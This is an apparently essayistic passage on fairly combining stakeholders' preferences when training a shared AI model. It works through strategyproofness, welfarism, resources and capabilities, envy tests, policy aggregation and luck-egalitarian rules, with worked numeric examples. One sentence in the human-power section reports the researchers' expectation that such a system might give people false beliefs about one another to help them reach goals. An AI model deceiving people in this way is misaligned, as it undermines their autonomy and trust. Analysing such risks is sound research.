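A random dictatorship meets both requirements in their strictest form, but developers can't always calculate its choice probabilities from anonymous comparisons. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and a third of people's favourite in the second. This problem doesn't arise in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, where each choice is between two responses.

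Kim and colleagues therefore work out which populations are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy that stays close to them. The comparisons limit how many people can have each option as their favourite. If A beats B 60 percent of the time but beats C only 30 percent, at most 30 percent of people can like A best.

These requirements limit how over-represented a group can become, but an individual may still gain by lying. They also depend only on people's favourites, so a compromise that everyone ranks second is guaranteed no probability, even though it may be the option an egalitarian wants.

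*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes another approach, by Hao and Duan, in which labellers give feedback in turn and developers gradually shift weight towards the most accurate one. This makes sense when a question has an answer that developers can check. But someone who honestly prefers terse answers isn't less accurate than someone who prefers thorough ones. If developers measured accuracy by agreement with other labellers, they would take weight away from labellers with minority preferences and encourage people to copy the majority.

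### Do labellers really lie?

The evidence here that strategic labelling is a problem consists of proofs and simulations. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* constructs its dishonest labellers, and Sun and colleagues chose their groups' false reports themselves. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved their result about lying mathematically, and used real people's choices only to compare how those people would fare under different training methods. None of this is field evidence, so developers can't use it to estimate how common such lies are.

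The motive to misreport probably varies widely. A paid annotator who will never use the model has little reason to work out how her labels affect it. A hospital that shares a model with its competitors has much more to gain, and it can afford to hire someone who understands the training method.

If some annotators were lying, it would be hard to tell from existing label data, because understating looks like carelessness and exaggerating looks like care. An experiment could distinguish lying from carelessness or care by having the same people label similar responses twice, once for a model they will share and once for a model only they will use.

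## Measuring resources, capabilities or envy instead of satisfaction

Measuring satisfaction can cause problems even when every report is truthful. One stakeholder may be hard to please, and a low exponent then gives her extra weight. Another may be content only because she has learned to expect little. Developers could avoid both problems by comparing what people receive, or what they are able to do, instead of how satisfied they feel. They could also check whether anyone would rather have what somebody else has.

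Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, defines welfarism as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on people's utilities in that state. Maximising the sum of utilities is welfarist, as is maximising the lowest utility. The same is true of maximising any other power mean of rewards, as long as the rewards represent satisfaction.

Prospect's review of Ronald Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* credits Sen with observing that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do. Men therefore need more resources to reach the same level of satisfaction, so equalising satisfaction means giving them more. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have shrunk to fit a person's circumstances.

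Suppose two people need a model's help equally, but one has learned to expect little and gets 2 units of satisfaction per unit of share, while the other gets 1. The first person's share is 0.39 at p = −2 and 0.33 under maximin. When p is positive, the same difference increases her share. If both instead gain satisfaction at the same rate, and low expectations add 0.2 to hers whatever the model does, her share is 0.40 for every p below 1, including p = 0. A training method that elicits truthful reports would not correct this, because her reports are already truthful.

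### Equal resources

Rawls's primary goods, such as income and opportunities, are one measure that doesn't depend on how people feel. To use resources in a power mean, developers replace each stakeholder's reward with the amount of the resource she gets. In the sharing example, each stakeholder then gets half at every exponent below 1, not only under maximin. Nobody can gain by misreporting her rate, because developers don't use it.

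If there are several resources, someone has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another. In 1981 Dworkin proposed an auction for this purpose. Williams and Otsuka, in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, debate his theory. Dworkin imagines castaways on a desert island who start with equal numbers of clamshells and bid for everything on it. They keep dividing the lots and bidding until nobody wishes to repeat the auction. The result passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, which means that nobody prefers another person's bundle to her own. (Whether people with expensive tastes should bear the cost of them is a question for the next section.)

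More than one division can pass the envy test. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019), a set of lecture notes, points out that two sets of prices can both pass it but leave people differently satisfied. Since the theory has no other test for prices, it gives no way to rank the two results.

People can also bid strategically in an auction for something they will share. A stakeholder who wants correct answers can let others pay for them and spend all her clamshells on tone, which is another form of free-riding.

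Health and talent are resources too, but no auction can transfer them. Dworkin therefore imagines an insurance market in which equally wealthy people know how common each misfortune is but not whether they will suffer it. Society then pays blind people, for example, the amount of cover that people would have bought against blindness. If a remedy is so expensive that nobody would have insured against needing it, people who need it get no compensation for it. Williams considers this an advantage over absolute priority for the worst-off, because the cost to everyone else limits what the worst-off can claim.

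Otsuka objects that a partially compensated blind person still envies a sighted person's combined health and wealth. To remove all such envy, a society with severely disabled members would have to accept what he calls "mutually shared misery". He thinks equality of resources requires this, though other values may outweigh it. Dworkin replied that people should face equal risks but needn't be equally well off once those risks have turned out differently. Dworkin's version seems more useful for training, since full compensation could again mean training the model almost entirely for one stakeholder who remains badly off.

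Under an insurance scheme, someone can gain by faking a condition that it covers, but a diagnosis is usually easier to check than a claim of dissatisfaction.

### What people can do with their share

Equal resources can leave people unequal for reasons that have nothing to do with their attitudes. Sen describes a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. If utility grows with the square root of income, the sum of their utilities is largest when the disabled person gets a fifth of the total income. He then has less money and also gets less utility from it. Equal incomes would be better for him, but he would still have half the pleasure-wizard's utility.

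Dworkin's insurance might not help him either. Someone who had an even chance of being either person and wanted the highest expected utility would choose to have only a fifth of the income if she turned out to be disabled, since money would then do less for her. Insurance works better when a disability creates an extra need. Suppose a disabled person must spend 0.2 of the total income on equipment before the rest benefits her, but then benefits as much as anyone else from what remains. Someone who didn't know which person she would be would give 0.6 of the income to the disabled person, which covers the equipment in full.

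Sen himself proposed comparing capabilities, meaning what a person is actually able to do or be, such as moving about freely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* traces the concept to this lecture. Williams explains that Sen thinks primary goods are the wrong measure because people differ in how well they can turn the same goods into capabilities.

In the sharing example, a1 and a2 could stand for how much each stakeholder becomes able to do per unit of share. The arithmetic is unchanged, so maximin still gives four fifths of the model to stakeholder 2. But his rate of 1 now reflects a limit on what he can do with the model, and it would be the same however fussy or contented he was.

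Measuring capabilities therefore deals with stakeholders who are hard to please, but not with those who are hard to help. A stakeholder whose capabilities grow by only 0.01 units per unit of share would again get 99.75 percent of the model under maximin. Rawls's final reply to Sen suggests limiting help to what restores people to the level of normal, fully cooperating members of society, provided the cost doesn't endanger other essential spending. That level is vague. Williams notes that being unable to work clearly puts someone below it, but that it's harder to say whether infertility does.

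Someone can still gain by pretending to be less able than she is, so developers who test what people can do with a model would have to rely on them to try their best.

### An objective based on human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, turn a similar idea into an objective for AI systems. By a person's power they mean her ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whichever of them she actually has. A goal is a set of states of the world that she might want to bring about. For person h and goal g, let V_h(g) be the probability that she would attain g if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. The objective combines these probabilities in three steps:

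X_h = sum over possible goals g of V_h(g)^ζ

W_h = log₂ X_h

U = −(sum over people h of X_h^(−ξ))^η

X_h is roughly the number of goals that person h can attain, and W_h expresses this number in bits. U is the AI system's reward at one moment. The system acts to raise the total of U over time but doesn't fully maximise it, because the formula may omit something important about power.

The parameter ζ (zeta) gives weight to reliability, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has X = 2, or one bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, she can attain each of four outcomes with probability 1/2. Her X is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits of power.

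The parameter ξ (xi) sets the inequality aversion. At any one moment, ranking states by U is the same as ranking them by the power mean of everyone's X_h with p = −ξ. The parameter η (eta) affects only trade-offs over time. Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1, so p = −1.

This value is meant to protect a person's last choice. If two people have two options each, the sum inside U is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the system leaves one of them with a single option, her term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however many options the other person gets. But the protection fails with three people. If they have two options each, the sum is 1.5, and the system can reduce it almost to 1 by leaving one person with a single option and giving the other two a huge number of options.

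In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a closely related objective from axioms and generalise this result. If k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains for k other people who start with one bit each can justify removing someone's last bit. Protecting that person against gains for 1,000 others therefore requires a ξ of about 10. At that setting, an extra goal for someone who can attain one counts about 1,040 times as much as an extra goal for someone who can attain two. If the system can barely help the first person, she has the same influence as any hard-to-satisfy stakeholder at a very low exponent.

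People with adapted preferences fare better under this objective than under one based on satisfaction. The system doesn't try to learn what anyone wants, so it doesn't count a person as well off just because she has stopped wanting things out of her reach. She also can't gain by denying that she is satisfied.

She can gain by seeming less capable. The system relies on a model of how people behave. If that model halves her estimated chance of attaining each goal, X_h falls to a quarter when ζ = 2, and by the c^p rule her weight quadruples at p = −1. The list of goals can also distort her weight. If developers split each of her goals into two that she can attain equally well, X_h doubles and her weight halves, although she can do nothing new. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals and the level of detail in the world model could lead a system into wishful thinking.

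The evidence so far is mostly theoretical. In the 2025 experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one simulated human, whose goal was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing her goal. Because there was only one human, the experiment couldn't test how the objective divides power between people. Heitzig and Potham also expect some troubling behaviour, such as that the system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals.

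### Envy between users of different models

The envy test can also apply to the models that people receive. Let π_i be the policy of stakeholder i's model and r_i(π_i) her reward from it. The models are envy-free if, for every pair of stakeholders i and j,

r_i(π_i) ≥ r_i(π_j)

Both sides of the comparison use the same person's rewards, so rescaling them or adding a constant doesn't change the result. Developers never have to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

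If everyone receives the same model, π_i and π_j are the same policy, so the two sides are equal and the model passes the test, even if it gives a stakeholder nothing she wants. The test can fail only if people receive different things, such as personalised models, separate policies or shares of a training budget.

*Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) applies envy-freeness to algorithms that assign people to outcomes, such as those that choose which advertisements people see. Any number of people can receive the same outcome, unlike a slice of cake, so giving everyone their favourite is always envy-free. The test matters when the organisation has aims of its own, such as revenue, because it can pursue them only as long as nobody prefers somebody else's outcome to their own.

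An algorithm that is envy-free for the people in its training data may not be envy-free for new users. Balcan and colleagues prove that if developers put no restrictions on the algorithm, the sample they need grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a person. With ten features, a sample of about 520,000 people can be too small. A much smaller sample is enough if the algorithm randomises among simple rules from a limited family.

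*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) defines envy over groups instead. An algorithm is envy-free if nobody, before being classified, would prefer to belong to a different group, given how she would then behave.

*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check for envy in practice. An auditor occasionally shows one user the recommendations the system would have given another, and records how she responds. The method limits how much these trials can worsen her experience. Checking every user against every other would take too long on a large platform, so the paper also defines a weaker standard, under which most users must prefer their own recommendations to those of nearly all other users. The amount of checking this standard requires doesn't depend on the total number of users.

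Do and colleagues prefer the envy test to equal satisfaction, which usually requires making the best-served users worse off without helping anyone. Giving every user her best possible recommendations passes the envy test but generally leaves satisfaction unequal.

The envy test can miss serious neglect. Suppose a company trains good personalised models for English speakers and a poor one for a Yoruba speaker who knows no English. She doesn't envy the others, because their models would be even less use to her. The test does detect the neglect if developers compare training budgets instead of finished models, because she would envy the English speakers' budgets, which could have paid for a good model in Yoruba.

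A stakeholder gains little by falsely claiming envy if developers respond by offering a swap, because she prefers what she has. She has more reason to lie if they respond by spending more on her model.

For finely divisible private goods, maximising the Nash product gives an envy-free division without a separate test for envy. Suppose developers divide expert labelling and computing time between two groups that each train their own model. If the groups value these goods as the two stakeholders in the earlier example valued medication prompts and small talk, group 1 gets the labelling, for a reward of 9, and group 2 gets the computing time, for a reward of 5.

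Market prices explain why nobody is envious. When rewards add up across goods, giving stakeholder i a little more of good g raises the sum of logarithms by v_ig / r_i per unit, where v_ig is her reward per unit of g and r_i is her total reward. At the maximum, this rate is the same for everyone who receives some of g, and no higher for anyone else. If we treat it as the price of g, the labelling costs 9/9 = 1 and the computing costs 5/5 = 1. Each stakeholder's bundle then costs r_i / r_i = 1, so the division is the outcome of a Fisher market with equal budgets, also called a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Nobody envies anyone else, because everyone could have afforded any other stakeholder's bundle.

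Dworkin's clamshells serve as the equal incomes. Maximin on rewards doesn't guarantee that stakeholders won't envy each other. In the sharing example, it gives stakeholder 2 four fifths of the model, and stakeholder 1 would prefer that share to her own. The market doesn't stop people from lying about which goods they value, but a lie can at most double the liar's reward (see the section on the Nash product).

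### Ranking policies without comparing rewards

When everyone shares one model, developers can avoid comparing people's rewards by using only each person's ranking of the possible policies. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A stakeholder's score for a policy is the fraction of the space of policies, by volume, that she likes no better. A score of 0.9 means that she likes the policy at least as much as nine tenths of the alternatives.

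Changing the scale or zero point of her rewards doesn't change her ranking, so it doesn't change her scores. Developers can apply familiar rules to the scores. The max-quantile rule chooses the policy with the highest minimum score, and the Borda rule chooses the one with the highest total. In the sharing example, the scores are x and 1 − x, so the max-quantile rule gives each stakeholder half, whatever their rates.

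Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives every stakeholder a score of at least 1/e, or about 0.37. But a stakeholder can score well above this and still get little reward. If ten stakeholders each want a different response and get no reward from the other nine, an equal mixture of the ten responses gives each of them a score of 0.61 but only a tenth of her maximum reward.

Scores also depend on which responses developers include. In the three-response example, the max-quantile rule produces A 41 percent of the time and B otherwise. If developers remove C, which neither stakeholder wants, A's probability rises to 50 percent.

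A stakeholder can still gain by misreporting the shape of her rewards. If stakeholder 1 claims that B is worthless to her, the rule produces A 56 percent of the time. Her true reward rises from 0.82 to 0.87, and stakeholder 2's falls from 0.75 to 0.66. Alamdari and colleagues expect that no reasonable rule of this kind is strategyproof. They argue that manipulation would be difficult if developers inferred rewards from people's actions, because a manipulator would have to work out which actions lead to a useful false ranking. Labelling comparisons lets her convey a false ranking more directly.

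Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules in a simulation where an inspector can monitor only one of five warehouses at a time. The stakeholders cared about different warehouses, and their rewards had randomly chosen scales. The table shows the results after rescaling each stakeholder's reward to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index measures inequality, and 0 means everyone does equally well.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 stakeholders | Geometric mean, 5 stakeholders | Gini index, 10 stakeholders | Geometric mean, 10 stakeholders |
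|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin on rewards | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

With five stakeholders, leximin on the raw rewards produced far more inequality than the max-quantile rule, because it favoured stakeholders whose rewards had unfavourable scales. This shows that arbitrary scales can do harm, but not that ranking policies is better than range normalisation, because neither reward-based rule normalised the rewards first.

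Applying these rules to a language model would be difficult. Alamdari and colleagues say their methods need further work to go beyond thousands of stakeholders, situations and actions, and a language model can produce vastly more responses than that.

### The welfarist reply

A welfarist can reply that resources matter only for what they do for people. Half a model is worth nothing to someone who never uses it, and reserving it for her deprives somebody else. Sen objects to primary goods on similar grounds, because the same income does less for a disabled person. A welfarist may ask why this argument counts against measuring income but not against measuring capabilities, since an ability nobody would ever want to use also does nothing for anyone.

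This criticism applies strongly to the power objective, which gives as much credit for a goal nobody has as for one a person has pursued all her life. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns people's goals and gives more weight to the likely ones. This would answer much of the criticism but also give people a new reason to lie. Someone who claimed to want mainly things she can't get would appear to have little power, so the system would give her more weight.

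The welfarist reply is less convincing about people who have learned to expect little. A welfarist can say that contentment isn't the same as welfare, and that what counts is what a person would want if she knew what others have. But developers can't learn this from her labels, so they would need other evidence, such as how often the model answers her questions correctly or helps her finish a task. Someone who cares about capabilities would collect the same evidence.

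The two views still disagree about a person who gets accurate, useful answers and as large a share of the model as anyone else, yet remains dissatisfied. A welfarist counts her dissatisfaction as a loss that a better model might reduce, while someone who equalises resources or capabilities would give her nothing more.

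## Discounting dissatisfaction for which people are responsible

Someone who stays dissatisfied with an accurate, useful model may have made herself hard to please. Ronald Dworkin's example is Louis, who deliberately cultivated his tastes and now needs old claret and plovers' eggs to be as content as other people are with ordinary food. An objective that equalises satisfaction would give him extra money for claret, at the expense of people who are content with less.

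Many egalitarians think Louis should pay for his own claret, because they want to compensate people for bad luck but not for the results of their choices. This view is called luck egalitarianism, a name that *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer and Trannoy, 2013) credits to Elizabeth Anderson. If developers could identify the dissatisfaction for which people are responsible, they could leave it out of the objective and still use a low exponent to help everyone else who is badly off.

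### Where responsibility begins

Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, describes two people with £10 each. A hamburger costs £2 and a steak costs £10. Harry gets 10 units of satisfaction from a hamburger and 1 from a steak, while Steve gets the reverse. Harry can therefore get 50 units by buying five hamburgers, but Steve can get only 10, by buying a steak. Steve once had Harry's taste but deliberately changed it. The main views differ on when Steve should get extra money.

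| View | When Steve gets extra money |
|---|---|
| Equality of welfare | Always, because his £10 buys less satisfaction |
| Dworkin, 1981 | Only if he would rather not have his taste |
| Richard Arneson, 1989 | Only if he never had an equal opportunity for satisfaction |
| G. A. Cohen, 1989 | Only if he could not have avoided the disadvantage |
| Cohen, 2004 | Also if he cultivated the taste because he judged it valuable |

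Dworkin holds people responsible for the tastes they identify with, but he treats cravings, which people wish they didn't have, as handicaps. He refuses Louis extra money because Louis already has a fair share, which Dworkin doesn't define by satisfaction.

*What Is Equality?* (Dworkin, 1981) also uses this idea of fair shares to argue against making people equally successful in their own eyes. How much Jill should regret about her life depends on what she was entitled to expect. If she was entitled to an equal share of resources, and we take resources from Jack to make her as successful as he is, she gets more than her fair share by the theory's own assumption, and Jack can complain.

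Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, replies that shares could be fair when they give people equal opportunities for satisfaction. This is Arneson's view. Louis's request also fails under it, because he had the opportunity to be content with less. People who gambled and lost, or who gave up satisfaction for an ideal, get no compensation either.

Cohen objects to making identification the test. In his example, Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and hates fishing, which he can. Paul never chose to love photography, but he doesn't wish to stop loving it. Dworkin would give him nothing, while Cohen would subsidise his hobby. Cohen also points out that some people with cravings have never reflected enough to wish them away, and that it would be unfair to deny them help for that reason.

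Cohen doesn't fully accept Arneson's view, because he thinks satisfaction isn't the only thing that matters. He imagines a man whose legs are paralysed and whose arms move well but hurt severely afterwards. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair even if he were unusually cheerful, so they care about more than satisfaction. They would also pay for medicine for the pain, although he can move his arms better than most people can, which shows that abilities aren't their only concern either. Cohen therefore wants people to have equal access to "advantage", which includes both satisfaction and abilities.

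In 2004 Cohen revised his view, as Knight explains, to ask whether a person is responsible for the cost of a taste rather than for the taste itself. If steaks cost £2 when Steve learned to like them, and he couldn't have foreseen the rise to £10, he deserves compensation. This matters for a shared model because a taste is often expensive only because few people share it. In the earlier example, ten people want terse answers and one wants thorough ones, and she gets 9 percent of the model at p = 0. If the others wanted thorough answers too, she would get everything she wanted. Even if she chose her taste, she didn't choose the others' tastes, which are what make hers expensive.

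Cohen also now distinguishes tastes based on a value judgment from "brute" tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke. He thinks it unreasonable to expect people to give up something they judge valuable, so he would generally compensate them for tastes of the first kind, even chosen ones. Knight doubts that this would leave many chosen tastes uncompensated, because someone who deliberately cultivates a taste must see some point in doing so, and someone who acquires one by experimenting has judged the experiment worthwhile. Cohen's revised view therefore comes close to equalising satisfaction, which would bring back the problem of Louis. Knight suggests instead that a value judgment might reduce a person's responsibility for her taste. Developers would then need a theory of responsibility to decide by how much.

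### Evaluating everyone at the same taste

The economist Marc Fleurbaey's rule of conditional equality holds people fully responsible for their tastes. Developers choose a reference taste and calculate how satisfied each person would be if she had that taste, given her actual circumstances and share. They then maximise the lowest of these hypothetical rewards.

In the sharing example, stakeholder 1 gets 4 units of reward per unit of share and stakeholder 2 gets 1. Suppose stakeholder 2 also got 4 until he cultivated a demanding taste. Before that, maximin gave each of them half the model and a reward of 2. Afterwards it gives stakeholder 2 four fifths of the model, and both rewards fall to 0.8.

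If developers use a rate of 4 as the reference, they count his reward as 4 × (1 − x). Each stakeholder then gets half the model again. Her reward returns to 2 and his is 0.5, so his taste lowers only his own reward. The case for doing this is fairness to her, since he already had no incentive to cultivate the taste, which cut his reward from 2 to 0.8 even under ordinary maximin.

Counting his rate as 4 instead of 1 is a change of scale, so its effect depends on the exponent:

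- At p = −1 it cuts his weight to a quarter, and his share falls from 0.67 to 0.50.
- At p = 0 it changes nothing.
- At p = 1/2 it doubles his weight, and his share rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

When the exponent is positive, conditional equality therefore helps the person with expensive tastes. Without conditional equality, the objective gives him a smaller share because he gains less from each unit.

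Range normalisation would also divide the model equally here, but it would do so whatever the reason for a low rate. Suppose stakeholder 2's taste alone would give him a rate of 2, but a speech impairment halves this to 1 because the model often misunderstands his dictation. With the reference taste and the same impairment, his rate would be 2. Maximin on the hypothetical rewards gives him two thirds of the model, which compensates him for the impairment but not for his taste. Normalisation gives him half, and ordinary maximin gives him four fifths.

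The choice of reference can also affect the result. Suppose stakeholder 1 gets an extra unit of reward however the model is divided, because it works in her native language. If x is her share of the model and the reference rate is 4, the hypothetical rewards are 4x + 1 and 4 × (1 − x), and equalizing them gives her 0.375 of the model. With a reference rate of 2 she gets 0.25, and with a reference rate of 1 she gets nothing.

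If both stakeholders actually have a rate of 1 and developers use the reference of 4, her true reward is 1.375 and his is 0.625. They have identical tastes, yet he remains worse off because of his language. A reference close to most people's tastes would reduce this problem, but people with unusual tastes could still get too much or too little compensation for their circumstances.

### Comparing people at the same rank of effort

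Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, avoids a reference taste by comparing each person with others in the same circumstances. His rule has four steps:

1. List the circumstances for which people are not responsible, such as native language or disability, and sort people into types that share them.
2. Rank the members of each type by effort, which covers everything that affects their outcomes and for which they are responsible.
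3. At each rank, find the lowest outcome among the types.
4. Average these lowest outcomes over all ranks, and choose the policy with the highest average.

Let v_t(q, π) be the outcome under policy π of the person in type t whose rank is q, where q runs from 0 to 1. The rule maximises

the average over all q of [the minimum over types t of v_t(q, π)]

We could apply this to tastes by ranking people who kept their tastes modest above people who cultivated expensive ones.

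Roemer uses ranks because circumstances affect how much effort people make. Suppose effort in an advantaged type is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and effort in a disadvantaged type between 0.25 and 1.25. An effort of 1.25 is the highest in the disadvantaged type, but three quarters of the advantaged type exceed it. Comparing absolute effort would hold people responsible for belonging to a type in which effort is usually low.

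The table applies the rule to three policies, with two types of three people each. Each list gives the outcomes for the people with low, middle and high effort.

| Policy | Outcomes of type 1 | Outcomes of type 2 | Average | Minimum | Roemer's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| K | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 4, 5 | 3.67 | 1 | 3.33 |
| L | 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.33 |

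The average is highest under J, although type 2 does much worse than type 1 at every rank. Maximin selects L, which helps the worst-off person but leaves almost everyone else with less than under K. Roemer's rule selects K, which nearly closes the gap between types but leaves large differences within them. Roemer describes the rule as egalitarian about circumstances and utilitarian about effort.

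Under Roemer's rule, one person who is very hard to please can't dominate the objective. The person with an outcome of 1 under K accounts for one of the three ranks, and with 100 people in each type, she would account for one in 100. However low her outcome is, an extra unit of reward for her counts the same as an extra unit for anyone else whose outcome is the lowest at their rank.

But to apply the rule, developers must know each person's type as well as their rewards. Roemer adds in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity* that the researcher must decide what kind of advantage to measure, which circumstances matter and which policies are feasible.

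### Finding out what people are responsible for

A set of comparisons doesn't show how a labeller acquired her tastes. Roemer applies his rule without measuring effort by assuming that more effort always improves a person's outcome, and that effort explains all differences in outcome between people of the same type under the same policy. Under these assumptions, someone at the 30th percentile of outcomes for her type is also at the 30th percentile of effort for that type. Developers who made the same assumptions could use fitted rewards to rank the members of each type.

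However, this approach counts any circumstance missing from the list as effort. If developers recorded language but not disability, they would treat a disabled person's low reward as her own doing. Roemer acknowledges this and calls the assumption politically conservative. In his study of US school spending with Julian Betts, he says, the assumption made the calculated policies less generous to disadvantaged pupils than they should have been, though still quite compensatory.

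Roemer also admits that his method doesn't separate effort from luck. With fitted rewards, it wouldn't separate effort from measurement error either. Even so, it should be less sensitive to such errors than maximin. Suppose everyone in two types has a true reward of 1, and developers measure type 1 exactly but make errors in both directions for type 2. Type 2 then looks worse in the lower half of the ranks and better in the upper half, so the two types have equal weight. Under maximin, only the person with the most negative error would count.

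Developers could instead ask people about their tastes, but the answers would often be unclear. Cohen thinks it's very hard to say whether many grumpy people can be blamed for their grumpiness. He accepts that his view may depend on the problem of free will, and says that this is "just tough luck". He adds that choice is a matter of degree, so a person who knew more about the consequences of a choice has less reason to complain about them.

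Developers can make conditional equality reflect partial responsibility by counting a stakeholder's rate as somewhere between his actual rate and the reference rate. In the sharing example, counting stakeholder 2's rate as 2 gives him two thirds of the model under maximin. He gets half if he is held fully responsible and four fifths if he is not held responsible at all. Cohen criticises Rawls for ignoring partial responsibility. Rawls says that people have "some part" in forming their preferences, yet holds them fully responsible for expensive ones. He also says that effort depends partly on good fortune, but concludes that it should earn no reward.

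Roemer raises a further problem for Dworkin's distinction between preferences and resources. A person's upbringing is a resource she didn't choose, and it shapes her preferences. If she isn't responsible for having had poor parents, it's unclear why she should be responsible for tastes she acquired from them. Developers who know about her family can partly address this problem by comparing her only with people from similar families.

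### Passing off tastes as circumstances

If developers discount dissatisfaction that comes from tastes but not from circumstances, people have a reason to misdescribe their tastes as circumstances. Suppose stakeholder 2 has a rate of 1 because of tastes he cultivated, so the developers count his rate as 4. If he persuades them that an impairment lowered his rate, his share under maximin rises from one half to four fifths, and his true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Stakeholder 1's reward falls from 2 to 0.8.

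The incentive reverses when the exponent is positive. At p = 1/2, a person with a real impairment would gain by calling it a taste, because developers would then count his rate as 4 and raise his share from 0.20 to 0.50. At p = 0, neither claim changes his share. Developers can check some claims, such as those about language or a diagnosed disability, but nobody can easily check whether a person chose to like thorough answers 20 years ago.

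Lying about one's type has a different effect under Roemer's rule. If a well-off person claims to belong to a badly off type but reports her rewards honestly, she makes that type look better off and reduces its influence on the model, so she has to understate her rewards too. One such person has little effect in a large type, but if all the members of a type understate their rewards together, they can make it the worst-off type at every rank, and Roemer's objective then depends only on their reports.

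### When people choose badly

In 1999 Anderson objected that luck egalitarianism abandons people whose troubles are their own fault. Her examples include a negligent, uninsured driver who is badly hurt in a crash he caused. If only bad luck justifies help, an ambulance crew has no reason of justice to save him. She also objected that deciding who deserves help requires officials to make intrusive and insulting judgments about people's lives.

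The same could happen to users of a model. Suppose someone ignored a free course on how to ask the model about her medication, and now often gets dangerous answers. Conditional equality would evaluate her as if she had taken the course, so the objective wouldn't give her more help however badly she fares. Roemer's rule would still count her outcome, but it wouldn't give her priority over more careful people in the same type.

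Luck egalitarians can reply that justice isn't the only reason to help people. Cohen says people should be equal only as far as other values allow. He mentions a similar worry about intrusion, in which an official from the "Ministry of Equality" asks people whether they are unusually happy today. He accepts that this could be a reason to equalise resources instead, if doing so were less intrusive, but says it wouldn't make equality of satisfaction any less egalitarian.

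This reply seems reasonable, but it means developers need a second rule for people who have chosen badly. They could guarantee everyone a minimum reward and apply the filter only to rewards above that minimum. With a minimum of 0.6 in the sharing example, stakeholder 2 gets 0.6 of the model instead of 0.5, and stakeholder 1's reward falls from 2 to 1.6.

But if his rate were 0.01, no share of the model could bring him up to 0.6, and trying to get him there would leave her with nothing. A minimum defined by satisfaction therefore brings back the problem of people who are hard to please. It would be safer to define the minimum by something developers can check, such as accurate answers about medication, and to guarantee it regardless of the user's past choices.

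A guaranteed minimum also differs from equality when there isn't enough for everyone. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units are available. If each person got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Developers who guarantee a minimum still have to decide what to do when they can't provide it for everyone.

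### Responsibility in fair machine learning

Researchers in machine learning have used these ideas mainly to interpret fairness criteria for decisions about individuals. One common criterion, also called equality of opportunity, requires people who qualify for a positive decision to have the same chance of getting it in every group. A bank meets it if applicants who would repay a loan are equally likely to receive one whatever their group. In Roemer's terms, the groups are types and the ability to repay counts as effort.

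In 2019, Heidari and co-authors interpreted several existing fairness criteria as special cases of equality of opportunity. This makes each criterion's assumptions easier to see. For example, treating repayment as effort holds loan applicants responsible for whether they can repay, even if they were born poor.

Hertweck and colleagues argue that such comparisons between fairness criteria and theories of justice are too simple. Most theories of justice describe how individuals should fare, while the fairness criteria compare group averages. In their view, developers should first decide on the right distribution between individuals. Because no real system achieves that distribution exactly, developers should then check whether the deviations harm some groups more than others.

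Using Roemer's or Fleurbaey's rule to combine stakeholders' rewards, as in the examples above, extends this work from decisions about individuals to the training of a shared model. Hertweck and colleagues' second check would be useful here too. Suppose developers wrongly attribute 5 percent of native speakers' complaints to taste, but 30 percent of second-language speakers'. Even if the developers are right about what people are responsible for, their mistakes will mostly take help away from people whom the model already understands less well.
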